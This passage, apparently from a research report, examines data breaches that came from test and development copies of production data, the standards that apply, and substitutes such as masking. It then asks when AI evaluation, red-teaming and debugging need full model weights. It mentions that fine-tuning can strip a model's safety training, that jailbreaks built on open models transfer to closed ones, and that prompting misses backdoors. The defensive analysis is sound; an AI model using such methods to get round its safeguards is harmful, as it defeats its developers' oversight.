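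Test and development systems can allow wider access than production systems. Microsoft's production network requires background checks, dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware login devices. Its corporate network, where debugging took place, allows email and web browsing, which give attackers more ways to take over an account. These differences exist whether or not the signing key was stolen by the route Microsoft suggested. Perceptics staff needed only a maintenance request and an open USB port to copy photos from the border equipment. They had completed their security and privacy training, but the equipment did not block the copying.

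Developers may also have more control over a copy than they would over the original. The SSA's risk assessment warned that giving developers administrative control would let them create services open to the public and import other production data. Rob Forbes, a security specialist interviewed by IT Brew, described a large retailer whose test platform accidentally used live customer data. The platform was connected to production databases, so changes made during testing also affected the live system. His team shut it down before an outsider found it, then asked why developers had been given administrator accounts.

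Many copies are also exposed to the internet, though a development server rarely needs to be reachable from outside the company. At Patreon, Imperva, OrangeTee and the Norwegian confederation, outsiders could reach the data or a machine that led to it, and they could probably reach Kiddicare's test website too. After their breaches, Patreon moved all its non-production servers behind a firewall and Imperva put its internal machines behind a private network by default, which both could have done before the thefts.

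Poor records make the thefts harder to detect and investigate. OrangeTee allows an unusually direct comparison because the same group took data from its development and production servers. The forensic expert identified the method of attack on the production server and narrowed the theft to between 24 June and 3 August 2021. The expert also found signs of malicious code on the development server, but could not establish how or when the data was taken. Better production logs may explain the difference, but the attackers may also have left fewer traces on the development server.

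Imperva used its logs to date the theft, but only after someone else had reported it. The company sells database monitoring software, but in 2017 the software did not work with the AWS service that held Imperva's customer data. Anand says Imperva now sends its cloud logs to a system that looks for unusual behaviour and has added alerts for important events.

Finally, nobody may be responsible for deleting a copy. Unlike a failed live database, a forgotten snapshot can remain in storage without anyone noticing. Imperva found unused and experimental machines during its investigation and shut them down. The Hungarian telecoms operator Digi kept a test database long after it was needed.

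Kiddicare's first investigation may have missed its test site for a similar reason, if staff checked only the systems they knew held customer data. Perceptics had 105,000 licence plate images from CBP projects, some from a contract that ran from 2008 to 2010. CBP had authorised their use to improve its licence plate readers, but Perceptics kept them beyond the one-year limit, which shows why someone needs to check that data has been deleted.

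### How the organisations found out

In five of the seven confirmed cases, the organisation learned of the breach from someone outside it. Customers and a security company alerted Kiddicare, a person seeking a bounty alerted Imperva, and the attackers emailed OrangeTee. Norway's cyber security centre alerted the sports confederation. CBP found out from a news article. Perceptics had told the main contractor, Unisys, about a week earlier, but Unisys did not immediately pass on the warning.

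Outsiders raised the alarm in four of the six cases that remain if the Norwegian exposure is left out because nobody has shown that a theft took place. The number could be higher, since Patreon and the Toronto school board have not said how they found out. None of the seven organisations has credited its own monitoring.

These figures probably overstate how often outsiders are the first to notice, because a company that stops an intruder before any data leaves may have nothing to announce. But the figures also omit thefts that nobody has noticed.

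Most of the outside warnings came because someone did something visible with the data. Scammers texted Kiddicare's customers, and OrangeTee's attackers demanded money, as Uber's had in 2016. A thief who wanted to run a stolen AI model in private would have no reason to contact its developer or publish the files.

In the theft at Microsoft, a customer noticed an intrusion that the provider had missed. The State Department had paid for a premium service that logs each time someone opens a mailbox item, and had written its own alert for unusual access. The alert, which staff called "Big Yellow Taxi", had raised false alarms before, but the Cyber Safety Review Board reports that when it went off in June 2023, staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft had not detected the theft of its key, and customers without the premium service could not see the log that revealed the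 intrusion.

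## What do the rules say, and can testing do without real data?

The main security standards do not ban production copies outright, and most let an organisation test with live data if it protects the copy to the same standard as the original. Patreon's public debug server would have failed that condition. European privacy law adds a time limit, which the Hungarian telecoms operator Digi broke by keeping a test database for nearly 18 months.

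### What each standard requires

The most precise rule is in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle card payments. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5* reproduces the wording of version 4.0.1. A business must keep live primary account numbers (PANs), the long numbers on payment cards, out of pre-production environments unless it treats those environments as part of its cardholder data environment and applies every relevant PCI DSS requirement to them. The cardholder data environment is the guarded section of a business's systems that handles card details. An assessor must read the business's policies on this and watch how its staff test software.

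An earlier version, 3.2.1, barred live PANs from testing and development with no such exception. Cloudaware's *6.5.5 Live PANs are not used in pre-production environments* lists the old rule beside the current one.

Numbers from expired cards may still count as live. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.5*, banks often reissue a card with the same number and a new expiry date, so a business must confirm that an old number can't make payments or enable fraud before treating it as exempt. The requirement covers only card numbers, so Kiddicare's use of names and phone numbers on its test website would not have broken it.

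*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers live data of every kind. Its control *SA-3(2)* requires an organisation to approve, document and control any use of live data in pre-production, and to protect the pre-production environment at the same impact or classification level as the live data in it. If the theft of a customer table would do serious harm, a test server with a copy of that table needs the safeguards of a high-risk system.

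The Social Security case shows the difference between the two parts. The agency's chief information officer authorised the cloud system in writing, which goes some way towards meeting the first. But Charles Borges alleged that the copy lacked independent security controls, and if he is right, the authorisation did nothing to meet the second.

NIST's *SA-15(12)* also requires organisations to make developers minimise personal data in development and test environments. Open Security Architecture's *PM-25 Minimization of Personally Identifiable Information Used in Testing, Training, and Research* reproduces a broader control, which recommends synthetic data and de-identification (removing the details that link a record to a person) where possible.

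Companies seek certification against the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO/IEC 27002 explains how to apply its controls. ISMS Directory's *Test information* quotes control 8.33: "Test information should be appropriately selected, protected and managed." According to High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.33 Test Information*, the guidance is that organisations should give the test system the same access controls as production, authorise and log each transfer of data, and delete the data immediately after use. ISMS.online's *ISO 27002 Control 8.33* says the control is meant to address weaknesses such as developers using "admin" as both the username and the password on a test system.

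This wording is loose enough to leave a lot to each organisation. One certified company could ban live data from testing while another allows it with a signature and a log entry. The *Standard for Protection of Test Data* at UNC Charlotte, an American university, turns the guidance into a specific rule by requiring documented authorisation each time someone copies production information to a test environment.

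PCI DSS and ISO/IEC 27002 have separate rules for test systems as a way into production. According to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3*, businesses must use access controls to separate pre-production from production so that weaknesses in one can't spread to the other. ISO's equivalent is control 8.31, and the guidance in High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.31 Separation of Development, Test and Production Environments* starts with putting the environments in separate physical or virtual domains. Neither rule protects production data that has already been copied into a test environment, as happened at Patreon.

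The FTC, which brought the Uber case, uses the Accretive case in its guide *Start with security* to recommend fictitious information for training and development. The agency has also warned about weak security in "dummy" environments, according to *Don't be a Dummy*, a law firm's article on JD Supra. The firm's own suggestions include removing personal details that a test does not need, copying production's security controls where possible and enforcing multi-factor authentication.

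Protecting a copy as strictly as the original removes much of the convenience that made people want the copy. Developers who can't read the live customer table should not be able to read the test version either. GitLab accepted this restriction when it let only database maintainers see the full output of tests on its cloned database. A company that wants all its developers to work freely with realistic data therefore needs a substitute for live records.

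### Digi's forgotten test database

In April 2018 a fault at Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers, stopped its web servers from reaching its database servers. Staff created a test database and copied into it the personal data of about a third of Digi's private customers. Digi later had no logs from the time to show why, so it relied on a tester's email and assumed that staff had wanted to keep subscriber data available during the repair, according to NAIH (2020), Hungary's data protection authority. Staff should have deleted the database after the repair but did not.

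Digi's public website ran on open-source software with a security flaw that had been publicly known for more than nine years. A fix existed, but the software's official updates did not include it and Digi had not installed it. The company regularly scanned its systems for weaknesses, but not this website. In September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security flaws to report them, exploited the flaw through a sorting field on the site and was able to list the contents of the test database.

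The hacker told Digi on 23 September and sent one row as proof. The flaw had exposed data about some 322,000 people. The test database held names, mothers' names, birth dates, home addresses, identity card numbers and bank account numbers, all unencrypted. The same flaw also led to a live database, but the leftover copy was the more valuable target because the only customer data in the live one was the names and email addresses of newsletter subscribers.

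Digi had not noticed the intrusion. It fixed the flaw, deleted the test database and offered the hacker a reward under a confidentiality agreement. Uber had made a similar deal, but Digi's hacker had taken only one row of data. Digi also reported the breach to the regulator within two days.

In May 2020 the authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000), roughly 0.2 per cent of its annual turnover according to the law firm Bird & Bird. It found that Digi had broken two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The first, purpose limitation, requires organisations to collect personal data for a stated purpose and not use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Under the second, storage limitation, they must not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than necessary. The authority also criticised the unpatched flaw and the lack of encryption.

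Digi went to court in Budapest, and the court there asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, how to interpret the two principles. The EU court answered in October 2022 in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022).

On purpose, the ruling largely favoured Digi. Copying customer records into a new database counts as further use of the data. If the new purpose differs from the original one and the customers have not consented, the GDPR requires a comparison that takes into account:

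- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which the organisation collected the data
- the nature of the data
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- the safeguards in place

Digi had collected the data to sign and carry out subscription contracts, and copied it to run tests and correct errors. The Court found a specific link between these purposes, because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers had signed up for. Customers could also reasonably expect a company to use their data in this way. Purpose limitation therefore does not stop a company from making a test database, as long as testing is compatible with the original purpose. The Court left the decision on compatibility to the Hungarian judges.

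The Court ruled that a company may not keep such a database for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors, and that the company must be able to show it has kept to this limit. Digi argued that it had failed to delete the data through an oversight, but the Court said this was irrelevant.

The Budapest court followed both rulings in March 2023. It annulled the purpose limitation finding about Digi's test database and upheld the storage limitation finding, according to Halász in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. That June, Hungary's supreme court refused to hear Digi's appeal, and two days later the authority set a new fine of 80 million forints, only a fifth less than the original.

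The judgment does not give companies general permission to test on customers' data. Digi was repairing the system that held its subscribers' records. If it had copied the same records to design a new product or fine-tune an AI model, the link to the customers' contracts would have been weaker. The Court also noted that nothing in the file suggested the data was sensitive. Nobody had asked it whether Digi needed the records of a third of its customers to fix the fault. Norway's regulator considered a similar question in the sports confederation's case.

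### Masking, tokens, subsets and invented records

The table shows what four common substitutes do to one record in the online shop's database, that of Aoife O'Brien, whose leap-day birthday stopped the voucher program.

| Version | Name | Date of birth | Town | Card number | Does the voucher fault appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Aoife O'Brien | 29 February 1996 | Ennis | 4929…2215 | Yes |
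| Masked | Maeve O'Hara | 14 March 1996 | Ennis | 5412…0937 | No |
| Tokenised (card number only) | Aoife O'Brien | 29 February 1996 | Ennis | 7310…8846 | Yes |
| Subset | Aoife O'Brien | 29 February 1996 | Ennis | 4929…2215 | Only if the subset includes her |
| Synthetic | Nora Lynch | 2 June 1994 | Limerick | 4111…1111 | Only if someone asks for a leap-day birthday |

**Masking** software first searches for columns that contain personal details. It then applies a rule to each one, such as swapping every name for another from a list, and permanently writes the false values into the copy. The rule must replace the same value the same way in every table. If O'Brien became O'Hara in the customer table and Murphy in the orders table, a test that matched customers to orders by name would fail even if the program worked correctly.

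The false name keeps its apostrophe, so testing with the masked row would still catch software that can't handle one, but the false birth date hides the voucher fault. Changing only the year, to 1992 for example, would preserve the fault but leave O'Brien's real birthday in the data. Whoever sets up the masking faces this choice for each column, because the unusual details that trigger faults are often the ones that identify people.

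A few real details can be enough to identify someone. Suppose the shop masks only names and card numbers, and that its 200,000 customers are spread evenly across 100 towns and 60 years of birth dates. Each town has 2,000 customers, and there are about 21,900 possible dates, so roughly nine customers in ten would be the only one in their town with their date of birth. Anyone who knew O'Brien's date of birth and home town could probably find the row and read the order history.

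Masking also misses personal details in places nobody thought to check, such as a note reading "call Aoife after 6pm". In Perforce's *The 2025 State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (2025), 90 per cent of leaders were confident they could find all the sensitive data in their non-production systems, but 20 per cent said difficulty finding it was an obstacle to protecting it.

Some masking rules shuffle real values instead of inventing new ones. A reader of Brent Ozar's blog described a routine at a large IT company that randomly reordered the values within selected columns. The reader said nobody could reverse it, but it lost patterns such as the concentration of a surname in one state. At the shop, shuffling birth dates would move 29 February to another customer, so the voucher program would still fail. The shop might miss faults that depend on two columns together, and a rare surname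 would still reveal that someone with that name was a customer.

Dynamic masking leaves the real values in the database and hides them from certain users when they view the data, so a thief who copies the database gets them all. Perforce warns against relying on this method alone in development and testing, although 76 per cent of the leaders in its 2025 survey said their organisations used it to protect non-production data.

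**Tokenisation** replaces a value with a random stand-in, called a token, and records the pair in a separate, guarded list. The same card always gets the same token, so the shop can still test whether its software adds up a customer's purchases or matches a refund to an order. It can't properly test features that depend on the real number. The first digits of a card number identify the card company and the last digit helps to catch typing errors, so a program might reject a random token. Some systems avoid this by making tokens that look like card numbers.

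Anyone who has the token list can reverse every token, so it must stay out of the test system. Even then, a shop that tokenises only card numbers leaves O'Brien's name and birthday readable. It could satisfy the PCI DSS rule on live card numbers, and a thief could still steal its whole customer list.

**Taking a subset** means copying only some customers, along with the orders and other rows that belong to them. If the shop copied a random 1 per cent of its 200,000 customers, the copy would have no leap-day birthdays about one time in four. Testing on it would also miss faults that appear only at full size, like the slow database changes that GitLab did not catch on its small staging database. Testers can choose unusual records, but only if they know which features matter. An unmasked subset still contains real details, so a thief would not need to re-identify anyone, but it exposes 2,000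 people instead of 200,000.

**Synthetic data** consists of invented records, which can come from a short script or from an AI model that has learned the patterns in the live table. Perforce says some products sold as synthetic data really mask live records, replacing every column instead of only the identifying ones. Invented records suit new applications that have no customers yet, and they can include cases that live data lacks, such as a voucher that expires next year. They miss cases that the tester doesn't anticipate and the generator doesn't produce. Engineers who test the software that runs AI models sometimes use dummy weights in a similar way, replacing the real weights with random numbers.

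If a tester invents every row, there is nobody to re-identify. A generator trained on live records carries more risk because it can reproduce an unusual record almost unchanged. It also has to read the live table, so the organization must protect the generator and its working files.

In 2025, Perforce questioned whether AI-generated test data could match production data in scale and realism. In September 2026, it launched a tool that generates test data with AI, according to The Datatech Times' *Perforce Delphix launches AI-native synthetic data tool for dev teams* (2026). Perforce says the tool keeps the relationships between tables intact and sensitive data inside the customer's own systems. The article is based on the company's announcement and does not test those claims.

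More organisations use masked production data than purely synthetic data. In Redgate's *2025 State of the Database Landscape* (2025), the shares were 38 per cent and 16 per cent.

Much everyday testing can probably do without live records, because testers can write down the rules they want to check. When a real customer triggers an unexpected fault, the team can add an invented record with the same feature and keep it for future tests. After O'Brien's complaint, the shop needs one made-up customer with a 29 February birthday. Real data is harder to replace in tests that depend on the whole dataset, like GitLab's timings and the IRS's matching of tax returns, and in the first investigation of a fault nobody understands. In those cases, the rules on access and deletion matter more than the choice of substitute.

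### How often do organisations make exceptions?

The usually quoted figures come from Perforce's annual survey. In the first edition, published in August 2024, Perforce (2024) reported that 86 per cent of organisations allowed "data compliance exceptions" in non-production environments and that 54 per cent had suffered a data breach or theft there. BetaNews' *Over half of enterprises suffer data breaches in non-production environments* presented the breaches as a result of the exceptions, but two percentages from one survey can't show that one caused the other.

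Perforce (2026) published the newest edition on 21 July 2026, working with the research firm Hanover Research. Most of the 518 respondents were managers or directors. More than half worked for employers with at least 25,000 staff, and 31 per cent were in the United States, according to Perforce's *Respondents Snapshot* (2026). Eighteen per cent worked in software engineering and only 2 per cent in software testing.

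This time 84 per cent of organisations allowed exceptions, the same as in 2025. The question was "When does your organization allow data compliance exceptions in non-production environments?", and respondents could choose several answers.

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| We use data minimisation | 47% | 48% |
| We allow use of a limited data set | 36% | 38% |
| If the business accepts the risk | 10% | 29% |
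| The person concerned has given explicit consent | 14% | 12% |
| We do not allow any exceptions | 16% | 16% |

The 84 per cent is everyone who did not choose the last answer, including organisations that practise data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than a task needs. NIST asks for this, so it is odd to count it as a gap in compliance. A limited data set can also be a precaution, because in US health privacy law the term means records without names and other direct identifiers. The answer closest to a waiver is "If the business accepts the risk", which 29 per cent chose in 2026.

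That share was 10 per cent in 2025, when the answer also included the example "is granted a waiver". The rise might be real, but the 2025 edition also surveyed a different sample, of 280 people.

The breach figures are harder to interpret. The share reporting a breach or theft rose from 54 per cent in 2024 to 60 per cent in 2025, then fell to 34 per cent in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 surveys asked whether the organisation had experienced one, with no time limit, so the true share could not have fallen within a fixed group of organisations. The drop is also too large to be chance alone in samples of this size. Most likely, the two surveys reached different kinds of organisation, or respondents understood the question differently. Perforce's introduction to the 2025 report says the breaches happened "in the past year", which the question did not ask.

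The answers also cover more than test systems, because Perforce counts business analysis and AI model training as non-production. A stolen sales report could therefore count as a breach, as a stolen test database would, and analysis was the most common use of sensitive data in Perforce's 2025 survey. The answers may also miss some breaches, because managers can only report those they know about, and in most of the confirmed cases the organisation learned of the breach from an outsider.

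Perforce has a commercial interest in these figures. Its blog post on breaches quotes the 60 per cent figure and ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration of its masking product. That does not make the answers false, and to its credit Perforce published the options that make its headline figure look weaker. But the 84 per cent should not be quoted as the share of organisations that waive their rules, and the breach figures are too unstable to give a rate.

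There appears to be no independent figure for how often organisations waive rules on test data or lose data from test systems. Maglaras and Janicke (2017), one of the few academic studies of the subject, noted that organisations and outside companies continued to use production copies for many kinds of testing. Brent Ozar's informal poll comes closest to an independent figure, but it measures copying, which does not always break a rule. One of his readers said their test environment had the same protection as production, and that their developers also handled customer support problems, so access was not an issue. If that is accurate, their unmasked copy could comply with both the NIST control and the Australian government's rule.

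## Which tests of an AI model need its full weights?

Engineers copy customer data from production into test systems, but model weights usually move in the other direction. Researchers create them on training machines, save them as checkpoints, and test and adjust them before sending a finished version to the production servers. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes this process at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Training jobs write checkpoints to shared storage, and later training stages and evaluation jobs load them from there. Engineers who are debugging can save checkpoints to a machine's local disk instead.

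The research environment may therefore hold the original weights and many earlier versions, even though its users need more freedom than a production system allows. The usual rules for test data are written for cases where the original is in production. NIST, for example, asks organisations to protect a test environment at the same level as the live data copied into it. An AI developer that kept its strictest controls for its production servers could leave the original weights less protected than the copies in production.

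Weights also can't be masked. The online shop could turn Aoife O'Brien into Maeve O'Hara because most software tests only need a name in the right form. An evaluation of a model, however, measures the behaviour that its exact weights produce. If the developer shuffled the weights or replaced them with false ones, the model would write nonsense and the evaluation would be useless. Smaller changes, such as rounding, leave the model working, but a stolen copy would work too. Encryption protects the files in storage, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them.

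### One question, from test script to server

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a new model answers chemistry questions, and uses Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). If the model is behind an API, the test script needs only an access key and a server address, as UK AISI's *Model Providers* explains. Fu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *ServerlessLLM*, describe what happens at the other end in a system that loads models on demand. Put together, the steps are:

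1. The script sends the first question to the developer's server as a chat message.
2. A program called a router looks for a machine that is already running the model. If there is none, a scheduler picks some free GPUs, the chips that do the calculations.
3. A newly chosen machine downloads the checkpoint from remote storage. The weights pass through its disk and main memory into the memory of its GPUs.
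4. The GPUs use the weights to calculate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
5. The server returns the text, and the script compares it with the correct answer and records a mark.

The tester's computer never holds the weights, but by step 4 they can be in remote storage, on the server's disk, in its main memory and in its GPUs. Fu and colleagues recommend keeping checkpoints on the servers' own disks and in their memory so that models start faster. A server with eight GPUs can have 64 terabytes (TB) of fast disk space, enough for many models.

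Testing a model through its live service adds no copy of the weights, because the service has already loaded them. An unreleased model has no live service, so the developer must load a copy onto a server to test it. ByteDance's evaluation jobs loaded checkpoints onto separate machines thousands of times in six months.

Inspect can also run a model on the tester's own machine, according to UK AISI. The tester runs the same script with a different model name in the command, and the tester's machine loads the weights. If an evaluation report names only the tool and the questions, readers can't tell from it whether the tester's machine loaded the weights.

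### What each task needs

| Task | What the tester needs | Does a machine need the full weights? | What a substitute can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | API access | Yes, the inference server | A small model can help debug the script |
| Red-teaming through an API | API access | Yes, the inference server | An open model can help develop attacks |
| Fine-tuning to find hidden capabilities | A fine-tuning API, or the weights | Yes, and the job may save a second set | A small model can help debug the method |
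| Study of internal workings | Internal activity, and sometimes the weights | Yes | A mock model can help develop the method |
| Tracking down numerical errors | Depends on the fault | Only if the fault needs the real values or full size | Dummy weights or a small model can reproduce some faults |
| Crash dumps of GPU memory | The place where the program failed | The crashed machine may, but the dump need not | A dump without memory contents is often enough |
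| Speed and load tests | A server that does the same amount of work | Usually not | Dummy weights can replace the real ones |

### Evaluation and red-teaming

A score applies only to the model tested, so the final run has to use that model and not a smaller one. The tester can still learn a great deal through an API, without a copy of the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that a developer can offer a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters around it. This helps the tester tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to.

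An API can also return the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the correct option in a multiple-choice question, a tester would need about 100 attempts on average to see the correct answer once. With the probabilities, the tester needs only one request to find that chance. The probabilities can also help an outsider work out details of the model's size and design, which is one reason developers are reluctant to provide them.

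Red-teamers can test a model through an API, using prompts written by hand or generated by a program. Some attacks also need weights, because they rely on calculating gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the model towards a particular output. But the weights can belong to another model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who worked out the attack on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then tried it on the closed one.

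### Fine-tuning and the study of internal workings

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can leave the dangerous knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety measures. An evaluator who wants to know what a thief could do with the model can therefore fine-tune it the same way and test it again.

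The machine that does the fine-tuning needs the full weights, and the job produces a new version of them unless it saves only the changes in a small add-on file. The new version may be worse to lose than the original because it no longer refuses harmful requests. The evaluator does not have to hold either version. For example, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 by sending examples through an API, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

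Researchers who study a model's internal workings look at its activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to users' politics. With API access, the auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. With access to the activations, the auditor can also train a simple program to predict from them which kind of user the model was answering. If the program can't do this, the model is less likely to be treating the two differently, though a better program might find a difference that this one missed.

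Research on what a particular model has learned needs that model's full weights. A researcher can still write and debug the method on a small open model first.

### Numerical errors in serving

Serving software can produce wrong answers without crashing. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a feature of SGLang, a program for serving language models. A background process keeps the weights in GPU memory so that a server can restart in under a second. The process shares only the raw numbers with the restarted server. Some compressed formats rearrange the weights as they load or store extra information elsewhere, and a server that received only the raw numbers would "silently serve wrong numerics". SGLang therefore stops with an error if the feature is used with those formats.

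To find a fault like this, an engineer can run the same input through the suspect server and one known to work, and compare the results. Dummy weights may be enough, since both servers should calculate the same result from the same random numbers. But a model with random weights can't answer questions correctly, so its answers can't be used to check accuracy, and the random numbers may lack the unusual values that trigger a fault. A small open model solves the first problem. In an example from NVIDIA, a tool tests the speed of a server running an open model with eight billion parameters (another word for weights), and can then check the model's accuracy with 200 maths questions.

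Some faults may appear only in the frontier model itself, because of its size, its format or the way it is split across machines. Engineers then have to load the real weights to reproduce them, just as they might need a customer's real birthday to reproduce a bug in a shop's software.

### Crash dumps of GPU memory

Microsoft suspected that a crash dump played a part in the theft of its signing key. GPUs can also produce crash dumps, and on an inference server, GPU memory contains the weights.

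NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* states that GPU crash dumps are off by default. When turned on, they include all the memory they can reach unless the user excludes some of it. Kaichao You's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), a guide for developers of the serving program vLLM, calls a full dump impractical for a large model because it would contain hundreds of gigabytes. The guide recommends settings that leave out the memory contents.

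The smaller dump, which leaves out the contents of memory, is often all an engineer needs. In one of You's examples, a program fails when it tries to write to memory it isn't allowed to use, and the ordinary error message points to the wrong place. From this dump, the engineer can identify the faulty operation and see that it was trying to fill an area about a million times too large. Bugs that depend on the values in memory are harder to find this way. For those, the engineer can make the GPU stop at the fault and inspect its memory directly. This creates no file, but it gives the engineer access to a machine with the weights still loaded.

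Three details make full dumps easy to create or leave behind:

- Test systems are the likeliest place for them. You advises against turning the feature on in production, because it slows the GPUs, and suggests using it once engineers can reproduce the fault.
- They can outlast the test. Many jobs run in containers, temporary environments that disappear when a job fails, so You suggests sending dumps to permanent storage.
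- A program's own settings may not prevent them. NVIDIA says that dump settings made in the computer's environment before the program starts using the GPU override those the program makes later.

vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* describes how an engineer can also request a dump from a program that has stopped responding but has not crashed. A very large model runs on many GPUs, so a dump from one machine may contain only part of it. A thief would need the other parts to run the model.

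### Speed tests and dummy weights

Speed and load tests measure how many requests a server can handle and how long users wait. Much of the work a GPU does for each token depends on the number of weights, not their values, so random numbers can replace the real weights. The vLLM documentation lists a "dummy" option that does this, "mainly for profiling" (measuring performance). The code for this option downloads no weights.

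SGLang's *Benchmark and Profiling* describes the same option. The tester supplies only a configuration file, which gives details such as the model's dimensions. A developer may want to keep that file secret, but nobody can run the real model with the file alone.

Dummy weights at full size still need as many GPUs as the real model. Engineers who only want to know whether the software starts can use a much smaller model, such as Hugging Face's *tiny-random/step3-vllm*, a tiny, randomly initialized version of a real model. SGLang also has a simulator that predicts timings without a GPU.

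Random weights are a poor substitute for real ones in a few speed tests. Some servers save time by having a small model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks. The time saved depends on how often the predictions are right, and that can't be measured with random weights. Tests with random weights also skip the download, so they can't measure how long the real files take to arrive. For ordinary load tests, though, there is little reason to copy real weights to the test machine.

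### Three levels of access for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators need access to a developer's model, but there is no settled rule on how much. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out three levels of access, adapted from Charnock and colleagues. The report was published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google.

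| Level | Access to the model | Information supplied | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read outputs | Basic documentation | Finding vulnerabilities and giving basic assurance |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see token probabilities and selected activations, and fine-tune on the evaluator's own data | More detail on training, safety measures and test results | Bringing out capabilities that prompts miss |
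| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change the full weights, and see all activations and gradients | Training data, internal findings and security design | The most accurate risk assessments |

Charnock and colleagues intended the levels to clarify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which doesn't define it. They think AL1 corresponds to the code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to its "more innovative" methods.

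RUSI's version of AL3 includes the weights themselves. Charnock and colleagues define theirs by what evaluators can do, such as viewing and changing activations, and say evaluators can do this through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Readers therefore could not tell from an announcement that an evaluator had "white-box access" whether a copy of the weights had left the developer.

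Casper and colleagues make the main case that ordinary API access is not enough for some audits. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who only sends prompts can find failures but can't rule them out. Prompting is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. It gives little indication of why a model failed, so the developer may fix the examples in the audit but not the cause. Several of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models and would benefit from wider access, but these limits follow from testing with prompts alone.

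*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasises the strengths of black-box audits, which test the system as it behaves in practice, and argues that auditors should have at least this much access. The two positions are compatible, since a particular audit may need more than the minimum. Charnock and colleagues also point out that when auditors test the public version, its safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do.

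Stronger audits do not necessarily require the auditor to hold the weights. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each type of access allows. With what they call "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any procedure on the model through an API but cannot copy its weights. This allows every technique they list for testing the model, including gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of activations.

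In 2024, Casper and colleagues described the design of such an API as an open research problem, because some of the results an auditor might ask for could help to reconstruct the weights. In one proposal they discuss, auditors would write their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one, much as programmers can write software using invented customer records.

### How large is a copy?

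The size of a copy is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each one. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up 1 TB. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, and can compress it to one byte or half a byte (four bits).

| Space per weight | Size of a one-trillion-parameter model | Time to copy at 5 GB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2 TB | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| One byte | 1 TB | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
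| Four bits | 0.5 TB (500 GB) | 1 minute 40 seconds |

Fu and colleagues use this speed for a server fetching a model from cloud storage over a fast network. A thief copying the files out of the company would probably have a slower connection. The same calculation gives 140 GB for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at two bytes per parameter, close to the 130 GB that Fu and colleagues report.

A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger. Wan and colleagues explain that it can also hold a more precise copy of the weights and two running records for each weight, which the training method uses to decide how far to adjust it. At four bytes each, these three values per weight would add 12 TB for a trillion-parameter model. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need this extra data.

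Compression here means rounding each weight. At four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and each group of weights usually has a scaling factor that adds a little to the total size. The model loses some accuracy, generally more at four bits than at eight, but the loss is limited because its behaviour depends on many weights together and small rounding errors largely cancel out. Companies serve customers with compressed models because they are cheaper to run.

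A compressed copy is therefore still worth stealing. Hurel and colleagues define model theft as acquiring a "functional copy", and a four-bit version would meet that definition. A rival that wanted to continue training the model would prefer the full-precision weights, but a criminal who wanted help with cyberattacks could use the compressed ones straight away. Compressed weights are also quicker to steal and need less hardware to run. SGLang's *Backend* gives commands for running Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 16 GPUs in two machines at two bytes per weight, or on eight GPUs in one machine at one byte. The one-byte version takes up about 405 GB, which is close to the 500 GB that a trillion-parameter model would take up at four bits.

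## How often do evaluation, red-team and debugging setups hold full frontier weights?

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explain how each company protects its model weights, but neither gives the number of test or debugging systems that hold a full copy. The nearest evidence comes from two Chinese organisations that counted the jobs on their own AI machines. Their counts show that evaluation jobs load full weights onto test machines many times a day, but include much less information about red-teaming and debugging.

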